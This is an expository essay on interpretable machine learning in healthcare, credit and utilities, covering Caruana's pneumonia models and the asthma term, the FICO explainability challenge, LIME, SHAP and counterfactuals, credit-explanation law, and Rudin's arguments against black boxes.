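Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. They also tested the models on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the results in 2015:

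| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison left out neural networks, but in the 1990s they beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive models. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to the same patient records and found them about as accurate as neural networks. These results support Rudin's claim that inherently interpretable models seldom lose accuracy.

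### The asthma term in triage

The new model learned the asthma pattern too. Suppose its asthma term is −0.5 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so asthma multiplies the predicted odds of death by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. If a patient's other scores give her a 10% risk, asthma lowers her predicted odds from 0.111 to 0.067 and her predicted risk to 6.3%. A hospital that admits only patients above 8% would send her home because of her asthma.

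The 6.3% figure may be accurate for a patient who goes to intensive care, as most asthma patients in the data did, but it does not apply if she is sent home. If asthma without that care raises the log-odds by 0.5, her risk at home is 15.5%. As Lipton points out, using the model for triage would take away the aggressive treatment its predictions depended on.

The test score can't reveal this problem, because patients in the test data received the same kind of care as those in the training data. Correcting the asthma term would probably make the score slightly worse. Whether the term needs correcting depends on how the model is used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the uncorrected model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, while a hospital choosing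 the care needs to know what would happen without that care.

Caruana and colleagues say that an expert can either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They centre every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. But deleting the asthma term would still understate the danger, because the model would then treat asthma as irrelevant. Few asthma patients went without aggressive care, so the data are little help in choosing a positive value, and doctors would have to supply it. Chronic lung disease and wheezing are also among the 46 variables, and their terms may reflect part of the same treatment effect.

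The curves revealed errors that the 1990s project had missed. Like asthma, a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients seek care sooner and receive more of it. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at more than 30% for chest pain, 20% for asthma (a term of about −0.22) and 18% for chronic lung disease. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Anyone who suspected this could have changed that one input and compared the outputs, but nothing in the rules had given anyone a reason to.

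Lengerich and colleagues also looked for signs of treatment in intensive-care records that one hospital collected over three decades. High creatinine in the blood indicates failing kidneys, yet in the newest records the risk of death peaked at moderately high levels and fell at severe ones. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, which suggests that the sickest patients did better because they got more treatment. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause would take prospective studies. Their method finds suspicious curves automatically by testing for jumps and changes of direction. It could not have flagged asthma, because a yes-or-no variable has no curve to test, so catching that error required someone who knew that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia.

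### Reading a model one part at a time

Someone with patience could work through the pneumonia model by looking up 56 scores and adding them. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody could simulate it in reasonable time. It is still decomposable, and Caruana and colleagues consider it intelligible, because a doctor can read each term separately and, for any one patient, sort the terms by how much they add to the risk.

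They illustrate it with a patient whose predicted risk of readmission is 93%. Four of the six largest terms count earlier hospital stays, and the other two reflect large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. Together the six add about 1.5 to the log-odds. Raising the risk from the average of 8.9% to 93% takes about 5, so a doctor who stops after six terms has seen less than a third of the reason for the prediction. The doctor can find the rest by reading further down the list, which is exact, unlike an imitation of a black box.

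Interpreting a term also requires knowing how the data were recorded. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data support the curve across the normal range. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found a similar problem in intensive-care data, where the risk of death dropped sharply at one value of a measure of lung function. That value was the average, which someone had filled in for patients with no measurement, and staff often skipped the measurement for healthier patients.

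Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, tested how well doctors could inspect such a model. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours reviewing 85 terms. They found problems with 33 and could not interpret 17. Many inputs were engineered features, such as the spread of a patient's carbon dioxide readings over the last day, which doctors rarely consider on their own. The team removed 18 terms, five of them because the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting. The remaining 67 terms predicted readmission about as well as a black box with 1,423 inputs.

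The inspection also showed that people can misjudge a model even when they can read its parts. Team members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When they found a term hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful. Inspection can catch a pattern that contradicts medical knowledge, as the asthma term does, but it may well miss a false pattern that has a plausible explanation.

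The team removed all five pairwise terms, among others. The doctors could see what each heat map showed but not what it meant for patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* counts pairwise terms as intelligible because people can plot them, but *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that once age shares a term with cancer, the model no longer has a single contribution from age, and no single plot shows how age affects the prediction. In the same work, 25 people answered questions about a model of bicycle rentals. They got 34% right using a curve and heat maps, and 54% right using a new design that replaces each heat map with a few separate curves. Everyone saw the two designs in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gap. Still, the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert got only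 31% right with the heat maps.

Single curves also vary in how hard they are to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading various curves. The number of peaks and troughs accounted for 86% of the variation in the average ratings. The ratings don't measure whether people understood the curves correctly.

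### When the curves depend on each other

Even a smooth, well-labelled curve can depend on which other variables are in the model, as the weight on vaccination does in Lipton's flu example. Caruana and colleagues accept that adding or removing variables and retraining would change the remaining curves. Adding a variable for intensive care might reverse the asthma term, but a doctor deciding on admission doesn't yet know whether the patient will get that care.

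Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that if one variable's curve can be approximated by a sum of curves for other variables, training can add to the first curve and subtract from the others with almost no change in the predictions. If two variables are identical, a model can use either one. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended directly on three variables, then replaced one of the three with a variable that influenced it but did not directly affect the outcome. The typical error rose from 0.528 to 0.539. Both models were accurate and readable, but they differed in which variables appeared to matter.

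The same problem affects the Broward County data on rearrest. Chang and colleagues fitted several additive models of similar accuracy, but one showed no effect of race and another showed a strong effect. The first came from an algorithm that favours a few powerful variables, and the model can attribute to them the effects of weaker, correlated variables. Sparsity is usually considered an advantage in models for tabular data, but it can therefore hide a pattern that an auditor is looking for.

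Correlated variables can also mislead anyone who wants to act on a model. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes transparent models that gave substantial weight to staffing, which was correlated with size but had no causal link to the outcome. The models scored well on test data but were poor at predicting what would happen if someone changed an input.

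### Räz on simplicity

In *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) argues that no single scale of simplicity measures how interpretable a model is. He considers only how well a person can grasp the function that turns inputs into predictions. People grasp a linear model through its formula, since an extra year of age has the same effect for every patient. They grasp a decision tree by seeing how it divides patients into groups, and the prediction for one group can't be inferred from the prediction for another.

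Räz then compares two more flexible families. Generalized additive models (GAMs), in their basic form, allow almost any curve for each variable but no interactions between variables. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use simpler pieces but can multiply them together. For example, one piece might be zero up to age 65 and then rise in a straight line, while another does the same for breathing rates above 30. Their product adds risk only for patients above both thresholds. GAMs therefore have simpler interactions and MARS has simpler curves, so neither is simpler overall. Training a MARS model also involves two kinds of simplicity, because it penalises both extra variables and extra splits, and no theory determines how much weight each should get.

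Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and more complex interactions. A model can be simple in one of these ways and complex in another. A small tree that splits on age, then blood pressure, then cancer contains a three-way interaction but is easy to follow, while a smooth function of the same three variables is hard to plot. Räz argues that one can still state clearly what a person understands about a particular GAM or tree without having a common scale for both, just as mathematicians can check each proof even though they prove different theorems by different methods. He therefore doesn't conclude that interpretability is ill-defined.

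Räz answers Lipton's point about unstable weights by separating understanding *of* a model from understanding the world *with* it. A doctor who reads an asthma term of −0.5 has understood the model correctly, and goes wrong only by concluding that patients with asthma can safely go home. Räz sets aside the second kind of understanding, but a hospital that uses the model to choose treatment needs it.

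## Credit and insurance: reasons owed to applicants

A hospital can decide for itself how closely to inspect a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. Lenders have less freedom, because the law in the United States and the European Union entitles people to an explanation when they are refused credit. Banks can still make marketing and trading decisions without explaining them, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. A lender may therefore have to give a reason when it uses an estimate of default risk to refuse credit, but not when it uses the same estimate to choose who gets an advertisement.

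### The 2018 FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit scores many American lenders use, held a public competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO gave entrants about 10,000 anonymised applications from homeowners for lines of credit secured on their homes, with 23 facts from credit bureaus about each applicant. Entrants had to predict whether each applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did.

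A team that included Rudin submitted a model that people could read in full, and FICO gave it a Recognition Award. Accounts differ on whether submitting such a model broke the rules. Rudin writes that the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards. An abstract on the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* page says that the team "did not follow the rules". *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, the original entry by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), says that FICO wanted an explainable model, with explanations of the whole model and of single predictions, but did not necessarily ask for a readable one.

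FICO's announcement of the results mentions only accuracy and explainability. The main prize depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to read. FICO did not judge whether the explanations would help an applicant.

The team's model sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, or subscales, such as past delinquency and length of credit history. Each fact earns points from a short table, and the points within a subscale give a probability of default based on that subscale alone. The model then combines the ten probabilities:

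rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)) for each subscale k

r = σ(b + Σ αₖ rₖ)

Here fⱼ gives the points for fact j, αₖ is the weight of subscale k, the b terms are baselines, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The design resembles both a small neural network in which every internal unit has a name and the scoring systems that banks have traditionally built by hand.

FICO required the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain facts changed, such as falling as an applicant's "external risk estimate" rose. The team met this requirement by building the points from steps that can only add risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81), so she gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points on top of a base of −1.094, for a total of 1.799. An applicant with an estimate of 65 is above the first threshold, so she doesn't get its 0.782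 points and her total is 1.017.

The model was about as accurate as the black boxes. Chen and colleagues trained each competing method twice, once on the original facts and once on the same facts after cutting them into steps. These were some of the AUCs:

| Model | Original facts | Facts cut into steps |
|---|---|---|
| The team's two-layer model | – | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
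| XGBoost (trees added in sequence) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

Dividing the facts' values into ranges made more difference than choosing between a readable model and a black box. The 2018 entry's explanation is that each of the 23 facts already had a clear meaning, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. The result is good evidence for Rudin's view of tabular data, though it comes from a single dataset.

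Even this model is only partly transparent, because the external risk estimate summarizes other risk markers and the model doesn't include the calculation behind it. An applicant who loses points for a low estimate would have to look elsewhere to learn why the estimate was low.

Even with a readable model, a lender needs a procedure for choosing which parts to report. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the team's software picks the two subscales that add most to the risk and the two largest factors in each. Two of the resulting four reasons are that the applicant's average time on file is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the first condition also meets the second, so the list contains only three separate reasons.

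### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

Most people never see the formula behind their credit score, only brief comments on the score. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the same person might read that using less than 30% of her available credit is good, and lower is better, but also that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. They consider these comments contradictory. Both could be true, since she could open an account and leave it unused, but she can't tell how much either one counts.

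Post-hoc methods are meant to give more exact answers. Suppose a bank's black-box model uses only an applicant's debt and number of missed payments, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 40% or more. An applicant with $20,000 of debt and two missed payments has a predicted risk of 45%.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes perhaps a thousand altered copies of her application and runs each one through the black box. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula might show that her risk rises by 1 percentage point for each extra $1,000 of debt and by 8 points for each missed payment. By that estimate, she would have to cut her debt by more than $5,000 to get the loan.

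This estimate can be wrong even for her. The black box's predicted risk might drop sharply just below $19,500 of debt, and a straight line would smooth out that drop. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these local approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Engineers know where Newton's laws stop working, but an applicant who receives LIME's formula usually doesn't know where it does, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that without this information the approximation may mislead her.

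SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features, using a method from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. Suppose the average prediction for all applicants is 10%. If the bank gives this applicant's debt to everyone else and leaves their payment records alone, the average rises to 20%. If it gives them her missed payments and leaves their debts alone, the average is 25%. With both facts the prediction is 45%. The contribution of each fact depends on which one comes first:

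| Order | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10 points | 25 points |
| Missed payments first | 20 points | 15 points |
| SHAP value (average) | 15 points | 20 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 35 points, the difference between her 45% and the average of 10%. Any two numbers with that total would pass the same check, so passing it doesn't prove that the division is right. The 15 points for debt also don't measure what would happen if she paid it off. With her payment record unchanged, replacing her debt with other people's would lower her predicted risk by 20 points on average, from 45% to 25%. SHAP assigns debt only 15 because it splits the joint effect of debt and payment record equally between them. An additive model has no joint effect to split, so SHAP recovers the model's own curves, measured from their averages.

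A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the facts that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified". The bank can check this by submitting the altered application to the black box. If the new prediction is 39%, the statement is true of that model, however complicated the model is. Rudin's objection to explanations that are right only 90% of the time therefore doesn't apply.

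Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. Many changes might reverse a refusal, and the applicant needs the one that is easiest for her. She might be able to either reduce her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by half, or find a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender doesn't know which would be easier. She may not know either, and the answer could change if higher pay proves harder to get than she expected.

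The lender could reply by offering several counterfactuals and letting her choose. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people who ask "why?" usually want a contrast, such as why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. A counterfactual answers that question more directly than a list of weights does. Still, a published table of points would serve her better than a few examples, because she could use it to check any combination of changes, including ones the lender had not thought of. Rudin's objection shows that counterfactuals are a poor substitute for the whole model when someone is planning what to do next, but not that they are false or useless.

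### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how much such explanations convey about a black box. They reasoned that an accurate account of how a model uses each feature should be enough to reproduce its predictions. For SHAP, they plotted each feature's contributions against its values, averaged them into a curve, and predicted new cases by adding up the curves. They fitted only the overall level, so a second model could not make up for a poor explanation.

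Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to four kinds of black box on 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, with 20 random splits into training and test data. On the real datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, compared with 54% for LIME. Shuffling the values along each curve made the SHAP predictor worse than always guessing the average, so the test result depends on what an explanation contains.

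They also measured how well each predictor ranked the true outcomes. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900, the predictor built from SHAP 0.895, and the one built from LIME 0.845. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results tend to count against Rudin's position, since a user could keep the black box's higher accuracy and still learn nearly as much from SHAP as from an additive model.

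These figures are weak evidence about lending. AUC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, which 8 of the 13 real datasets have, and those eight cover subjects such as breast cancer, spam and wine quality. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known German credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, which makes curves uninformative. On FICO's credit data, the black boxes had no advantage over interpretable models.

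Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining lead in accuracy to interactions between features, which no sum of single-feature curves can convey. Explaining a black box with such curves therefore leaves out the part of the model that makes it more accurate. If the bank refused an applicant because of an unusual combination of facts, the curves would not show that combination. The additive model had no interactions, so its curves show all of its reasoning. The comparison did not include an additive model with readable pairwise terms, like those Caruana and colleagues added to their pneumonia model.

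Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being comprehensible. An explanation spread over forty features would do well on their test but be of no use to a practitioner. An explanation that concentrates on a few features isn't necessarily good either. When they deliberately damaged explanations with random noise, the damaged versions scored better than the originals about two times in three on two standard measures that reward such concentration.

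### What the law asks for

In the United States, the main statute requiring lenders to notify consumers when they take adverse action on credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. FICO presents this duty as a reason why lenders who use machine learning need explanations. In 2022 Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that refused applicants have a right to a specific explanation even if the company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, infer from this that the reasons must be completely faithful to the model. On their reading, a lender could not send applicants LIME's weights, because these only approximate the model's behavior. The law would not require a readable model, however, since a lender could still use a black box if it had a reliable way to find the true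 reasons.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. When it allows such decisions, it gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation under these rules had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice partly settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, explains that under an earlier ruling a credit score can itself count as an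 automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed her an explanation, even though the operator had refused the contract.

An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her score, so that the customer could check the result.

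The EU judges put more emphasis on whether the applicant could understand the answer. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

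European law thus requires reasons that are faithful and intelligible. It doesn't require a readable model or treat one as sufficient. A bank that sent a refused applicant its ten subscales and their tables of points might still have to explain what they meant in her case. A counterfactual alone probably wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't tell her how the bank used the rest of her data.

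The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Developers must make such a system transparent enough for the businesses that use it to interpret its output. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Neither provision requires the model itself to be readable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

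### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin thinks a right to an explanation is too weak, because companies can satisfy it with poor explanations. She has proposed two stronger rules for discussion. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The second would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

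The first rule needs a definition of "interpretable" that a regulator could enforce, and Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible. A regulator could write one for credit alone, but would also have to decide what counts as the same performance. The gap of 0.017 between the black boxes and the additive model in Selbæk and Hammer's study might be trivial for one lender and worth a lot of money to another. Rudin accepts that if the rule applied too broadly, companies might stay out of fields where machine learning could do some good. She suggests replacing the developer's licence income with a lump sum and then releasing the readable model to the public.

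The second rule avoids most of these difficulties, but a company could satisfy it with a half-hearted attempt at a readable model. In the FICO results, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.782 to 0.771 on the original facts, and a lender could report that gap as the performance lost by using a readable model. The gap disappeared after someone did the extra work of cutting the facts into steps. Rudin expects the threat of criticism to keep companies careful, but outsiders could criticise the comparison only if they had the data to repeat it.

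Some companies defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their scores. Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, people who raise their credit scores should also become more creditworthy. That is a reasonable aim, but Lipton's example of borrowers who request a higher credit limit to raise their scores shows that actual scores don't always achieve it.

### Readable to the lender, hidden from the applicant

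Neither mandate would necessarily let applicants see the model. Rudin suggests alongside the first mandate that developers publish their models, but a lender could build a simple, readable model and keep it secret. Chen and colleagues, who built the FICO entry, suspected that lenders would want to do this. They doubted that FICO would wish to release a readable model even if one existed, and thought they might have served the needs of FICO's customers more than FICO's own.

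Zhong and colleagues, who include Rudin, try to accommodate lenders' wish to keep their models secret. They worry that competitors could copy a model by submitting many applications and training their own model on the answers. Faithful explanations make copying easier, because each one reveals how the model treats a whole group of people. Lenders might therefore prefer a black box with vague explanations.

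Faithful Defense, a method by Zhong and colleagues, works with models made up of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. They call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant triggered, and it may add other conditions that are true of her. Suppose a rule refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. The lender could tell a 19-year-old that it refused her because her income is below $5,000 and she is 20 or younger. Everyone who fits that description is refused, but a competitor would not learn that the rule also covers older people. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation applies to as few past cases as possible without exceeding a set length. They tested it against three strategies for copying a model and report that it protected the model effectively.

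They defend the definition by pointing out that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people up to 20 and another for people over 20, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be one of the model's actual rules. The argument is logically sound, but the applicant is still likely to conclude, wrongly, that her age counted against her and that she might qualify at 21. Zhong and colleagues would warn her that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but not that one of the stated reasons made no difference. A counterfactual would be more useful because it would mention only her income.

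The proposal can therefore call an explanation "faithful" even if it does not match what the model computes. The proposal might also conflict with the law it is meant to satisfy. The EU ruling requires a description of the principles "actually applied", and an age limit that the lender added to protect its model seems unlikely to qualify. In the United States, where the law restricts the use of age in credit decisions, an explanation that cites the limit could even make a lawful refusal look like discrimination.

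### A definition for insurance prices

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, say that shareholders, regulators, customers and reinsurers all have an interest in the premiums insurers set, but that actuaries have no agreed definition of an interpretable pricing model. The paper proposes that such a model must meet domain-specific requirements that make "cause and effect within the model" transparent and easy to understand. This definition covers how the inputs affect the price, not what causes accidents.

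They list six requirements, some of which they describe as practical needs:

- The model gives an exact description of each variable's effect.
- It shows which variables interact and how.
- It ranks the variables by importance.
- It includes only variables with a significant effect.
- It respects known one-way relationships, such as a higher premium for a worse claims record.
- Its predictions change smoothly with certain variables.

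Laub and colleagues adapt the formula from Rudin and colleagues, replacing its single interpretability penalty with a separate penalty for each requirement that they do not build into the model's form. Their own model is additive, and a small neural network produces each curve in the sum. An actuary can plot the curve and see the variable's exact effect without knowing what the network's parameters mean. The model would therefore fail Lipton's test of decomposability but meet the actuarial definition. The definition also leaves room for judgement, since Laub and colleagues let the user decide how many variables and pairs of variables to keep.

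FICO's prize-winning credit model would have trouble meeting the last requirement. An external risk estimate of 63 earns 1.799 points and an estimate of 64 earns 1.017, so a difference of one in the estimate can noticeably change the predicted risk. Laub and colleagues regard rough changes like this as a possible sign of thin data, and actuaries have to justify their prices to others. But the steps help a loan applicant, who can look up her points in a short table and see exactly where the next threshold lies. A smooth curve from a neural network would give her no such table. Both models are additive and use tabular data, but the steps that help an applicant would count against the credit model in an insurer's pricing department.

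## Power failures in New York: when simple models match complex ones

Rudin had already seen a readable model match black-box models before she saw it happen on FICO's credit data. In 2007 she began working with Columbia University and Con Edison, New York's power company, to predict which of the city's manholes would smoke, catch fire or explode. She traces her interest in interpretable models to this project.

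### Manholes and trouble tickets

These accidents usually happen because the insulation on a low-voltage cable has broken down, often over months or years. Con Edison wanted to know which manholes were most vulnerable so that it could repair them first. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes records that nobody had designed for prediction. Dispatchers typed shorthand notes about each incident, known as trouble tickets, and wrote "service box" in at least 38 different ways. Manhattan had more than 61,000 of these tickets in a decade, according to Solar Daily. The cable records came from the accounting department, and the oldest dated from the 1880s or 1890s (Rudin has given both dates).

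At first, only about half of the cable records matched a known manhole. The team corrected spellings, allowed for clerks who had entered a neighbouring block, and chose the nearest candidate when one end of a cable was uncertain. This raised the share to about three-quarters. About 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, which helped the team find more mistakes. The dispatchers' codes for the type of trouble were also unreliable, because they disagreed with experts' reading of the tickets, so the team used the ticket text to judge how serious each incident was. For example, a mention of cable sizes suggested that a crew had replaced a cable.

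The final model scored each manhole using a weighted sum of facts about it. The team tested it on the Bronx, using records that ended in 2008 to predict events in 2009. Of the borough's 27,212 manholes, 18 had a serious event that year. The 10% of manholes that the model ranked most at risk included 8 of the 18, whereas a random 10% would include about 2.

Rudin's 2018 article reports that algorithms for predicting power failures in New York differed by at most 1% in performance when they used the same version of the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that boosting, which combines many small models, did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the logistic regression and comment on it, which helped the team correct the data and restate the problem. She concludes that interpretability made the predictions more accurate.

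Manholes with a high share of neutral cables, which normally carry no current, had often had serious events, so a model could have learned to treat these cables as a danger sign. However, the records showed only the cables currently in place, and crews often added neutral cables after an accident. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, the pattern reflected how people had responded to a danger. A model that relied on it would fit past accidents well but predict new ones poorly.

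Engineers could look for such problems with a tool that produced a "report card" on any manhole, including the reasons for its rank. Studying a single manhole had previously taken days. Radeva, Rudin and colleagues say in *Report cards for manholes* (2009) that the tool helped them remove outliers and falsely predictive variables.

The New York case is stronger evidence for cleaning data than for readable models. The readable model was most useful while the data still contained errors, but correcting 38 versions of "service box" or noticing an impossibly long cable doesn't require one. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues don't measure how much accuracy the engineers' comments added. They write that any reasonable algorithm will do well once the variables and outcomes are well constructed, which suggests that a black box trained on the corrected data would have done about as well.

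The same project also made predictions for Con Edison's control rooms. When a high-voltage cable fails, others have to carry its load, so operators need to know which is likely to fail next. The team's software used about 300 variables and built a new model every four hours, so no engineer could review each version before an operator used it. Engineers still recognised what the variables meant, but an operator in an emergency mostly needed an accurate ranking. Engineers planning a year of manhole repairs had time to ask for reasons.

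### Breiman's dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. His paper divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assumed that a simple process, often a linear one, had produced their data, and used the fitted model to identify the variables that mattered. Algorithmic modellers tried to predict accurately, whatever the model looked like inside. Breiman preferred the second approach but thought it made models harder to interpret, because "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this conflict the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, which he invented, predict better by combining many trees, but nobody can follow how all the trees work together.

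The idea that more interpretable models are less accurate became conventional. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) illustrated a call for research on explainable AI with a chart on which accuracy fell steadily as interpretability rose. Rudin objects that the chart had no scale on either axis and was not based on data.

Rudin argues that Breiman saw a conflict partly because he had the wrong simple models in mind. Unlike an additive model, a linear model can't represent a risk of rearrest that falls with age and then levels off. Breiman's method for building trees, CART, dates from 1984 and chooses one split at a time, so it can miss the best tree. He assumed that trees in general shared its mediocre accuracy. Modern computers can search for the best small tree directly, much as CORELS searches for the best rule list.

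Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made a similar objection in a published comment on Breiman's paper. He had found that all his models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data. His readable scorecard also did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm.

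Rudin and Breiman disagree partly about what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which covers many additive models and small optimised trees. If only linear models count, Breiman's claim that simplicity and accuracy conflict often holds. For example, logistic regression was the least accurate of the five models that Caruana and colleagues compared on pneumonia deaths. Linear models were good enough in New York, but Rudin says that many other problems need a little more complexity.

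### From noise to a simple model

Rudin's other reply to Breiman uses his own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

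R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ },

where L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model has an error of 0.32 and the margin is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with an error of 0.33 or less. With 7,000 people in the data, the best model makes 2,240 mistakes and the others in the set make at most 2,310. Membership depends on the class, the margin and the data. Some researchers measure the error on new cases instead, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) points out.

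Rudin's informal argument is that if there are many good models, at least one of them is probably simple. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why there are so many good models in the first place. In their account, the cause is noise, meaning that cases with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. They proceed in four steps:

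1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. If the true error is 5%, the error in a sample of 1,000 people typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points. If the true error is 32%, it varies by about 1.5 points.
2. The model that looks best on the training data therefore owes more to luck, and it does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on cases set aside, and switches to a simpler class, such as trees with fewer levels. Accuracy on new cases improves.
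4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all possible models comes close to the best one, so good models are easier to find. Some may be simpler still.

The researchers tested parts of this account by adding errors to the outcomes in real datasets. As they added more errors, the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases widened for trees of a fixed depth, and shallower trees gave the best results. They also showed the fourth step on 19 datasets.

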